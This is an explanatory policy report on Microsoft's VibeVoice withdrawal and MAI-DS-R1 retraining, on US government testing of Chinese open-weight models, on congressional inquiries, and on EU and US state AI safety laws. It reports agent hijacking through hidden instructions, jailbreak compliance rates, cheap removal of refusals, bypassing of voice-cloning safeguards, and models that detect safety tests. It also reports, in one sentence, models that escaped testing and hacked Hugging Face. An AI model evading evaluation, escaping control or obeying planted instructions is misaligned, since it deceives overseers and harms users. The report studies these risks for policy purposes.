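A watermark is a pattern in the audio that people cannot hear but software can detect. It can help an investigator who already suspects a recording. It gives little protection to someone answering the phone, particularly because Microsoft's model card refers third parties who want to check a file to a contact address. If the software adds the watermark after the model generates the speech, a user with the code can skip that step. Editing or compressing the audio may also damage the watermark. Wen and Innuganti (2025) tested a range of audio watermarks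 and found none that survived every distortion they tried. Their study predates VibeVoice, so it does not cover Microsoft's watermark directly.

Microsoft said it recorded requests in hashed form to detect patterns of abuse. Hashing turns text into a code that is hard to reverse, so the company could detect repeated identical requests without storing their words. But changing one word produces a completely different code, so the method is poor at recognising variations on a scam. Logging also works only when requests pass through a server that reports to Microsoft, such as one hosting an online demonstration, and not when the model runs on a user's own computer.

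Microsoft supplied voices for the Realtime model only as embeddings, the numbers that a tokenizer would normally calculate from a recording. Users can pick one of these voices but have no direct way to add a recording of someone else. Microsoft said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make speech start faster. The restriction is especially important because the model answers in a third of a second, which makes it much better suited to live phone calls than the August version.

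Ready-made voices should be harder to bypass in an open copy than the other measures, because the user would have to build a missing component, not just delete an existing one. A skilled user could still try to work out the voices' format and convert other recordings into it, perhaps starting from the tokenizer that Microsoft published in August.

### What a review could have found

Neither the paper nor Microsoft's pages for the model describe a release review, so they do not show whether one took place. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard should have applied to VibeVoice, but that is not evidence of what the team did.

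The tests that Peng and colleagues published measured quality. In one, 24 people each listened to about six hours of audio and rated how realistic, expressive and enjoyable it was. In discussing deepfakes, the researchers warned users to avoid misleading uses. They also advised against real-world applications "without further testing and development".

Outsiders also cannot tell who approved the upload. Hugging Face's *Furu Wei* shows that Wei's account was the last to edit Microsoft's page for the smaller model, around January 2026. Wei, who heads the development group, could therefore change a page published in Microsoft's name almost two years after the WizardLM-2 mistake. He may have needed approval before publishing a model, but the site's records would not show that.

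| | WizardLM-2 | VibeVoice |
|---|---|---|
| Time until withdrawal | About a day at most | Eleven days at most |
| Stated cause | The team missed a required toxicity test | People misused the model after release |
| Review before release | Incomplete, by the team's own account | Nothing public |
| What Microsoft took down | The new models and older ones by the same team | The code, the larger model and the demonstration |
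| What Microsoft's staff said would follow | Re-release once the test was complete | Repository disabled until misuse was impossible |
| What followed | No known re-release | Narrower models from December 2025 |

Completing every required test would not necessarily have prevented the misuse of VibeVoice, because a model can pass a test of its outputs and still be easy to misuse. A toxicity detector would find nothing wrong with the sentence "Mum, I've lost my phone, can you send the rent to this account?" An actor might agree to have her voice used to say it in a bank's training film, or a stranger might copy her voice to defraud her mother, and the audio could be identical. A tester can measure how close the imitation is but cannot tell from the output whether the person agreed to it.

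A broader review could still have anticipated the problem. Microsoft's list of forbidden uses includes ransom, social engineering (tricking people into giving away money or access) and getting past voice checks, so someone at the company had thought about them. A reviewer could have checked which safeguards would still work on a stranger's computer. Hardly any of those in the August release would have, and Microsoft could have responded by publishing only ready-made voices, as it did in December.

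There was also a reasonable case for release, because other open models could already clone voices and a fraudster did not need VibeVoice. The Decoder mentions Chatterbox, an open model from Resemble AI that runs almost in real time on a computer with 5 to 6 gigabytes of graphics memory. In the long-conversation test by Peng and colleagues, a model from Sesame scored 0.685 for similarity, almost the same as the larger VibeVoice model. VibeVoice mainly added length and natural exchanges between speakers, which are more useful for a fake podcast than for a fake phone call. Those alternatives still existed when Microsoft withdrew the model in September, so it evidently did not think that their availability settled the matter.

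### What people could still download

The MIT licence made the withdrawn parts easy to preserve. *VibeVoice ComfyUI*, an add-on for a popular program that runs generative models, includes Microsoft's code. Its developer explains that the original repository had disappeared and the licence allowed the copy. In August 2026, the larger model was also available as *VibeVoice-7B-hf* from a non-Microsoft account. That version works with Transformers, a standard software library, and comes with example code for cloning a voice from a recording. By then, a newcomer may well have found the larger model easier to use than in the days after its release.

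The withdrawal ended the demonstration, which people could use without installing anything, and may have put off casual users who did not want to search for a copy. Microsoft published no figures on misuse from before or after, so it is unknown how much the withdrawal prevented.

The restrictions in the December model, Realtime, do not apply to the two August models. Someone who wants to imitate a particular person can use either of those, and Microsoft still offered the smaller one a year after the misuse it had reported.

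## Chinese companies' models tested and re-released in the United States

Microsoft's researchers built VibeVoice on Qwen2.5, a model developed by Alibaba. Such reuse is common. Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. A US company that modifies or hosts a Chinese company's model has the weights but no authority over the team that trained it.

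### What a reviewer can check without the team

A reviewer with the weights can run the model privately as often as necessary, test it in several languages, try to bypass its safeguards and train it further. These tests show how the model behaves on the prompts the reviewer chose, but not what text the developer trained it on, which answers the developer rewarded or which faults the developer already knew about.

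NVIDIA, the US chipmaker, offers several Chinese models through its service. In its description of one, *GLM-5.2*, NVIDIA lists the size of the training data and how the data was collected and labelled as "Undisclosed". In its description of another, *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*, the company states that it neither owns nor developed the model.

Microsoft had much more power over the WizardLM-2 team in April 2024 than it has over DeepSeek. As the team's employer, it could ask which tests the team had run, demand the training data and order the team to complete the missing test. DeepSeek would not have to answer the same questions from Microsoft.

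Having the training data as well as the weights matters most for finding rare behaviour. For example, a model might write insecure code only when a prompt mentions a certain company. A tester could send 10,000 prompts that never mention the company and find nothing wrong. Somebody with the training data could search it for the examples that taught the behaviour, and the developer could retrain the model without them. The weights encode the rule, but researchers cannot yet reliably find such rules by inspecting them.

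*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, it will look safer in the results than it is in ordinary use.

### Microsoft's further-trained DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. R1 avoids many subjects that the Chinese government censors. Microsoft trained the published weights further and released the result as MAI-DS-R1. According to a summary of the training data (Microsoft, 2025), the training took place in March 2025 and the release in April. The summary gives the company's Redmond address but not the location of the team, which Microsoft calls only "the Microsoft AI team".

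Microsoft's model card for *MAI-DS-R1* describes two sets of training examples. About 110,000 came from Tulu 3, a public dataset, and covered safety and requests a model should refuse. Microsoft developed the other 350,000 or so, in several languages, on subjects where people had reported bias in R1's answers. The team then used DeepSeek-R1, the model it was correcting, to write the reasoning and final answers for both sets. The card does not explain how the team got open answers to questions that R1 usually blocked. The team may have asked repeatedly and kept the good answers, or reworded the questions.

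Microsoft measured censorship with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 tended to block. It counted how many the model answered and scored the answers' relevance from 0 to 4. It measured safety with 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test, and counted how often the model complied. It checked the final answer and the written reasoning separately, because a model can give dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer.

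The comparison included R1 1776, an earlier modification by Perplexity, a US company that runs an AI search engine. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts working for Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, and the company used a classifier to find 40,000 prompts about them.

| Microsoft's measure | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-topic prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
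| Fit of answer to question (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled in the answer | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled in the reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| Chemical and biological requests (answer) | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Cybercrime requests (answer) | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| Copyright requests (answer) | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |

Both US companies removed almost all of the blocking. The difference between 99.1 and 99.3 per cent is only about seven prompts, so MAI-DS-R1's main advantage over R1 1776 on these subjects is that its answers were more relevant. Microsoft wrote in the card's summary that the model "blocked" 99.3 per cent of the samples, but the table shows the opposite. Microsoft did not measure whether the answers were true. A model could answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests fully and relevantly while repeating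 the official Chinese account.

The published rates imply that R1 fulfilled 141 of the 320 harmful requests and MAI-DS-R1 fulfilled 67. Copyright requests accounted for 39 of the reduction of 74, so the safety result is less impressive than the halved total suggests. Excluding copyright requests, the failure rate fell from about 34 to 19 per cent. MAI-DS-R1 still fulfilled 20 of 52 cybercrime requests, compared with R1's 27, and 6 of 42 chemical and biological requests, compared with R1's 15. R1 1776 did slightly worse than R1 overall, which suggests that training a model to discuss censored subjects does not make it safer and may slightly weaken its other refusals.

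Fine-tuning can also damage skills that the new examples do not cover. R1 1776's score on mathematics problems in Chinese fell from 88.0 to 79.6 per cent, whereas MAI-DS-R1 scored 90.0 per cent. On a broad test of general knowledge, MAI-DS-R1 scored 87.0 per cent and R1 scored 86.7 per cent.

Microsoft ran these tests on its own model, although the harmful requests came from a public set that others can use. Microsoft's release review should also have covered the model, but the model card does not mention an approval. Microsoft did warn that R1's earlier limitations remained, "including security considerations". It could ask its own team about the 460,000 new training examples, but it could not ask DeepSeek's team about R1's far larger original training run. Modifying the model may also have given Microsoft legal duties, depending on the law and the amount of computation used.

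Microsoft's filters check prompts and answers by default when customers use MAI-DS-R1 through Azure, but downloaded copies run without them. Few people seem to use the model now. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* shows that no company had offered the model through its marketplace since 12 December 2025, and Microsoft's Hugging Face page, *MAI-DS-R1*, showed 284 downloads in one recent month.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

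CAISI, the federal testing centre, can evaluate an open-weight model without the developer's agreement because anyone can download the weights. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

**DeepSeek, September 2025.** The first of these evaluations compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged most in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best US model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than V3.1.

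The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents read while working. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those based on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, which is wording that gets round a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

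Microsoft based MAI-DS-R1 on the original R1, which by CAISI's measure was less secure than R1-0528. The model card for MAI-DS-R1 has no results for hijacking, so there is no public evidence that the extra training fixed this weakness. A company that connected MAI-DS-R1 to its email would have needed to test its resistance to hijacking separately.

CAISI also asked the models 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. It found four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in the DeepSeek models' answers as in those of the US models. This test complements Microsoft's because it examines what a model says when it does answer.

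**Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025.** When CAISI tested this model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. A reviewer who tested only in English would have called the model relatively uncensored. CAISI used an expanded set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with the September scores.

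**DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026.** CAISI (2026) ran this model on nine benchmarks and published results for capability and cost, but not for safeguards or political content. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. By DeepSeek's own figures, the gap was about two months.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school testing in which models are the students and tasks are the exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

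P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model therefore succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

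Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, judging that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released (CAISI, 2026). The full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), puts the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The figures below are percentage scores from that report.

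| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | No result | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in public software | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
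| GPQA Diamond: postgraduate science questions | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The models score almost the same on the science questions, and someone who looked only at those scores would conclude that the Chinese models had nearly caught up. The difference is clearest on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, so no developer can have trained on its answers.

GLM-5.2 was better defended than the earlier DeepSeek models. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. Automated attacks tailored to the model took more attempts to succeed than they did against other open-weight models, but fewer than against US closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak.

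CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks, with no stated malicious purpose, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models did. Refusing every exploit task would not obviously be right, because people who defend software also build attacks to test it. The biology result is harder to excuse on those grounds, although CAISI measured only how often the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the information was correct. The report contains no test of political content.

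Moonshot AI opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model together and published their results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable comparison models reached it in 20 on average.

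The testers also had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

This was a rare case of government test results coming out before the planned publication of a Chinese model's weights, but the governments had no power to delay publication. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI went on to release the weights.

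A newer model from Zhipu may have narrowed the cyber gap further. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that NIST had identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They also cited an unnamed US developer, which reported in September that the model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If so, Zhipu went from less than half of Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score to roughly matching that model in about three months. The committees gave no supporting scores, and a US developer has a commercial interest in warning about cheap Chinese rivals.

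### Objections to the tests

A tester can make a model look strong or weak by choosing what to compare it with. The September 2025 evaluation's claim that DeepSeek was more expensive rested on a comparison with one US model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance. For V4 Pro, CAISI published its rule for selecting the US models to compare. The rule excluded models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also says it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly.

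The comparison of safeguards is harder to defend as a comparison of models, because in the GLM-5.2 assessment CAISI tested the US models with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as they would run on a user's own server. That is the right comparison for a company choosing between a US service and a downloaded Chinese model. It is weaker evidence of which developer trained its model more carefully, because a filter is a separate program that anyone could put in front of GLM-5.2. Testing the US models with their filters off would show how much of the difference comes from the filters.

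CAISI switched off the US models' filters for the capability tests to measure the most those models could do. Their cyber scores are therefore higher than an ordinary customer could get from them, while the scores for GLM-5.2 are close to what anyone with enough hardware can get.

The second objection is that CAISI belongs to a rival country's government, and to the department that promotes US industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* noted that the report called Chinese models "adversary AI". Outsiders also cannot rerun the private benchmarks.

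The results do not look like propaganda, however. By mid-2026 CAISI had reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its US counterpart and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, and neither finding helps US companies. The UK institute's separate measurements of cyber ability closely match CAISI's. The institute found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). On 70 narrow cyber tests, GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, the same model that CAISI named. Britain is a US ally, but it has less stake in US companies' reputations.

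CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government, also found problems when it tested 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in July 2025, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT rated nine of the models medium risk and three low risk. It published most of its results without naming the models, so they cannot be used to confirm or refute CAISI's findings on any particular one.

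CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them itself, so its assessment avoided another common objection, that the tests confuse a Chinese company's online service with its weights. It checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores, but the results may not apply to Z.ai's own service, which could have extra filters. Kimi K3 was the exception among these tests, because the way it was hosted limited the testers to a selection of cyber evaluations. Public debate does confuse services with weights. The House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) warned that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, which is true of the app but not of a copy of the model that a US company runs on its own servers.

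Even a perfect test of the downloaded weights would give only a lower limit on the danger, because users can modify the model to remove its refusals. CAISI did not test versions modified in this way, and the House committees estimated that removing the refusals would cost a few thousand dollars in computation. Capability scores are therefore more informative than refusal rates for assessing the risk from dangerous knowledge. Refusal rates still matter to a company that needs its customer-service assistant to refuse inappropriate requests.

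### The House inquiry into US companies' use of Chinese models

On 29 April 2026 the two House committees wrote to the chief executives of Airbnb, the home-rental company, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that the committees asked how the companies used Chinese models, why they had chosen them and about any contact with the developers. The committees also wanted the employees involved to attend a briefing in person. Airbnb had built a customer-service assistant on Qwen. Anysphere had released its Composer 2 model in March and disclosed only afterwards that it had built the model on Moonshot AI's Kimi.

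John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee, said the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" that put Americans' data at risk. CAISI's main findings on DeepSeek describe weak defences, not deliberately planted flaws. The letter to Airbnb also warned that using such models through external systems could expose user data to organisations subject to Chinese law, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. That risk depends on where the company runs the model.

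In their letter to Anysphere, the committees made a different accusation, that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from US models and had trained their own models on them. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports that the committees accepted that distillation can be legitimate. They objected to the fake accounts and broken terms of service. Microsoft openly used a similar technique when it trained MAI-DS-R1 on answers from R1. Neither Anysphere nor Airbnb could easily check the accusation from the weights, because the best evidence would be in the US developers' account records or the Chinese developers' training data.

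Neither company immediately commented to the press in April, but both answered the committees. The committees added the delivery company DoorDash to the inquiry and published their report on 20 November. Airbnb said it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash engineers had downloaded or tried models from at least six Chinese companies. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of the models could take six months.

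Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customer data directly to China. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), from a small news site, found no allegation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken the law in the parts of the report it reviewed. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reported that none of the three immediately answered a request for comment on the report.

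The committees were mainly concerned that US companies would become dependent on Chinese models. They compared the models to the cheap Huawei equipment that US telephone companies installed and that Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace, and noted reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to China's best models. The comparison is imperfect, because if Beijing did restrict access, Airbnb could keep running the model it already has and would lose only later versions and improvements.

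The report also warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committees could ask Airbnb's engineers where the company ran Qwen and what customer data reached it, but the inquiry could do little about such differences because the people who knew how the model had been trained worked for Alibaba.

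## Which safety laws apply, and to whom

No AI safety law required the toxicity test that the WizardLM-2 team missed in April 2024. The European Union's AI Act entered into force that August, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. California, New York and Illinois had not yet passed their laws on advanced models. Even if all four laws had applied in their present form, they would probably not have required the test, because the fine-tuning used too little computation and the laws' risk assessments mostly concern much worse harm than abusive language.

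The team's location would hardly have mattered either, because legal duties depend on who develops or releases a model, where people can use it and how much computation went into training it.

| Law | Who has duties | Computation that triggers them | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A company that develops a model, or has one developed, and releases it in the EU under its own name | More than 10²³ operations (a guide, not a fixed limit) | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
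| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The same company, with extra duties | More than 10²⁵ operations (a presumption the company can contest) | As above |
| California, SB 53 | A company that trains a model or starts to | More than 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | More than 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | More than 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

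### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who that is. A provider can be based anywhere. If a company has another company develop a model for it and then releases the model, the company that releases it is the provider. Uploading a model to a public repository for the first time counts as placing it on the market, and the provider is the company that uploads it, not the site that hosts it.

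Microsoft would therefore be the provider of a general-purpose model that its Beijing researchers built from scratch, whether it employed them directly or through a Chinese subsidiary. An upload that skipped the internal review would probably count too, because the guidelines contain no exception for companies whose staff break internal rules. The Act's definition of supply requires a commercial activity, so Microsoft could argue that a free research release doesn't qualify, but that argument would be difficult for a company that sells AI services.

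The Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that does only one job is outside the general-purpose rules even if it exceeds that threshold, and the Commission gives the example of a model trained specifically to generate speech from text. VibeVoice is therefore probably outside these rules, even though it has been misused.

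Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

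Providers of open models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties. Unlike other foreign providers, they also don't need to appoint a representative in the EU. A model counts as open if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without paying, and if its weights and basic information are public. The Apache 2.0 licence on two of the WizardLM-2 models meets the licence condition. The Llama 2 licence on the third probably does not, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and the Commission lists such user limits among the terms that disqualify a licence.

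This exemption is hard to justify for testing. It lets open developers skip documenting how they tested the model and what they found. The Commission exempts them on the grounds that open models are already transparent, but it keeps the copyright and training-summary duties because published weights reveal little about the training data. The same reasoning applies to testing, since published weights don't reveal which safety tests the developer ran.

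Microsoft built WizardLM-2 8x22B on a model from Mistral AI, which raises the question of whether Microsoft counts as its provider. According to the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional. Those that do have duties only for the modification.

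Whether a company has duties as a provider depends on whose model its team starts with. If Microsoft's Beijing team fine-tunes a general-purpose model that Microsoft trained, the European Commission treats the work as part of that model's lifecycle, and Microsoft remains the provider however small the change. If the team fine-tunes Mistral AI's model in the same way, Microsoft probably has no duties as a provider.

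The one-third test also uses computation to measure how much a model has changed. Computation is a poor measure of lost safeguards because removing a model's refusals takes little of it, as the House committees noted. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly increased the systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only a guide. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

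Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a recall and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall would have little effect on open weights that people have already copied.

### California, New York and Illinois

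California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). It covers "frontier developers", which the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines by the computation they use to train a model. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report covering, for example, the model's intended uses and any restrictions. The law treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as a release, so publishing open weights counts.

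A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year has additional duties. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. For each new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The definition would not cover a model that insults its users or a cloned voice used to defraud one family.

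California's SB 53 leaves the choice of tests largely to the company but makes it follow the framework it publishes. If a large developer's framework promises a particular weapons test and a team skips it, the company could be breaking the law. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends the law's approach on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. But a company can write a vague framework and comply with it easily.

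California lawmakers deliberately excluded models below the computation threshold. An Assembly analysis lists this among the changes made to satisfy opponents, along with dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. The legislature acknowledged in the final text that less advanced models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that, after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wanted a tougher version of SB 53, which it had opposed. California then enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18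 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. These recommendations are not yet law.

New York amended its law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The state's Department of Financial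 Services can also make rules under the act, so the details may change without another vote.

Illinois went further than either. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in 2028. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

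All three laws can apply to companies based elsewhere. New York's covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that any developer whose models people can use in the three states is subject to their laws. A frontier model trained in Beijing would therefore be covered once its developer released it in those states.

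Courts could still limit what a state can regulate. The Civitas Institute, which criticizes broad state laws, argues that lawmakers should check whether they have the authority and competence to regulate how companies train and deploy AI. A state would probably have a stronger case for regulating a release to its own residents than for regulating a training run in China. The federal government has also actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

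### How much computation a fine-tune uses

A rough calculation shows how far WizardLM-2 8x22B probably was from these thresholds. The Commission's guidelines give a common approximation for training a language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

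The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixtral-8x22B, the base model here, uses about 39 billion of its 141 billion parameters for each token, so 39 billion is the better number for P. The token counts, 10 trillion for the original training and 1 billion for the fine-tuning, are assumptions.

- Original training: 6 × 39 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations
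- Fine-tuning: 6 × 39 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations

| Threshold | Fine-tuning alone | Original training |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | 0.23% of the threshold | 23 times the threshold |
| 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | 0.0023% | 23% |
| 10²⁶ (the three states) | 0.00023% | 2.3% |
| One third of the original training (EU, modifiers) | 0.03% | Does not apply |

On these assumptions, the base model is a general-purpose model under EU law but falls well below the state thresholds. The fine-tuning used far too little computation to make Microsoft the provider of the modified model. The team would have had to train on about 3.3 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original computation, more than 3,000 times the assumed amount.

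The answer for the fine-tuning doesn't depend much on the exact assumptions. The WizardLM team also used models to write and revise its training examples, and the Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data when it assesses systemic risk. If models of the same size wrote ten billion tokens to produce the one billion that the team kept, this would add 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations, since generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. The total would still be about one per cent of 10²³.

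The estimate for the base model is less certain. Using all 141 billion parameters in the formula would give 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and assuming 12 trillion tokens would put the result above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. This would overstate the computation, but the counting method can matter when a model is near a threshold.

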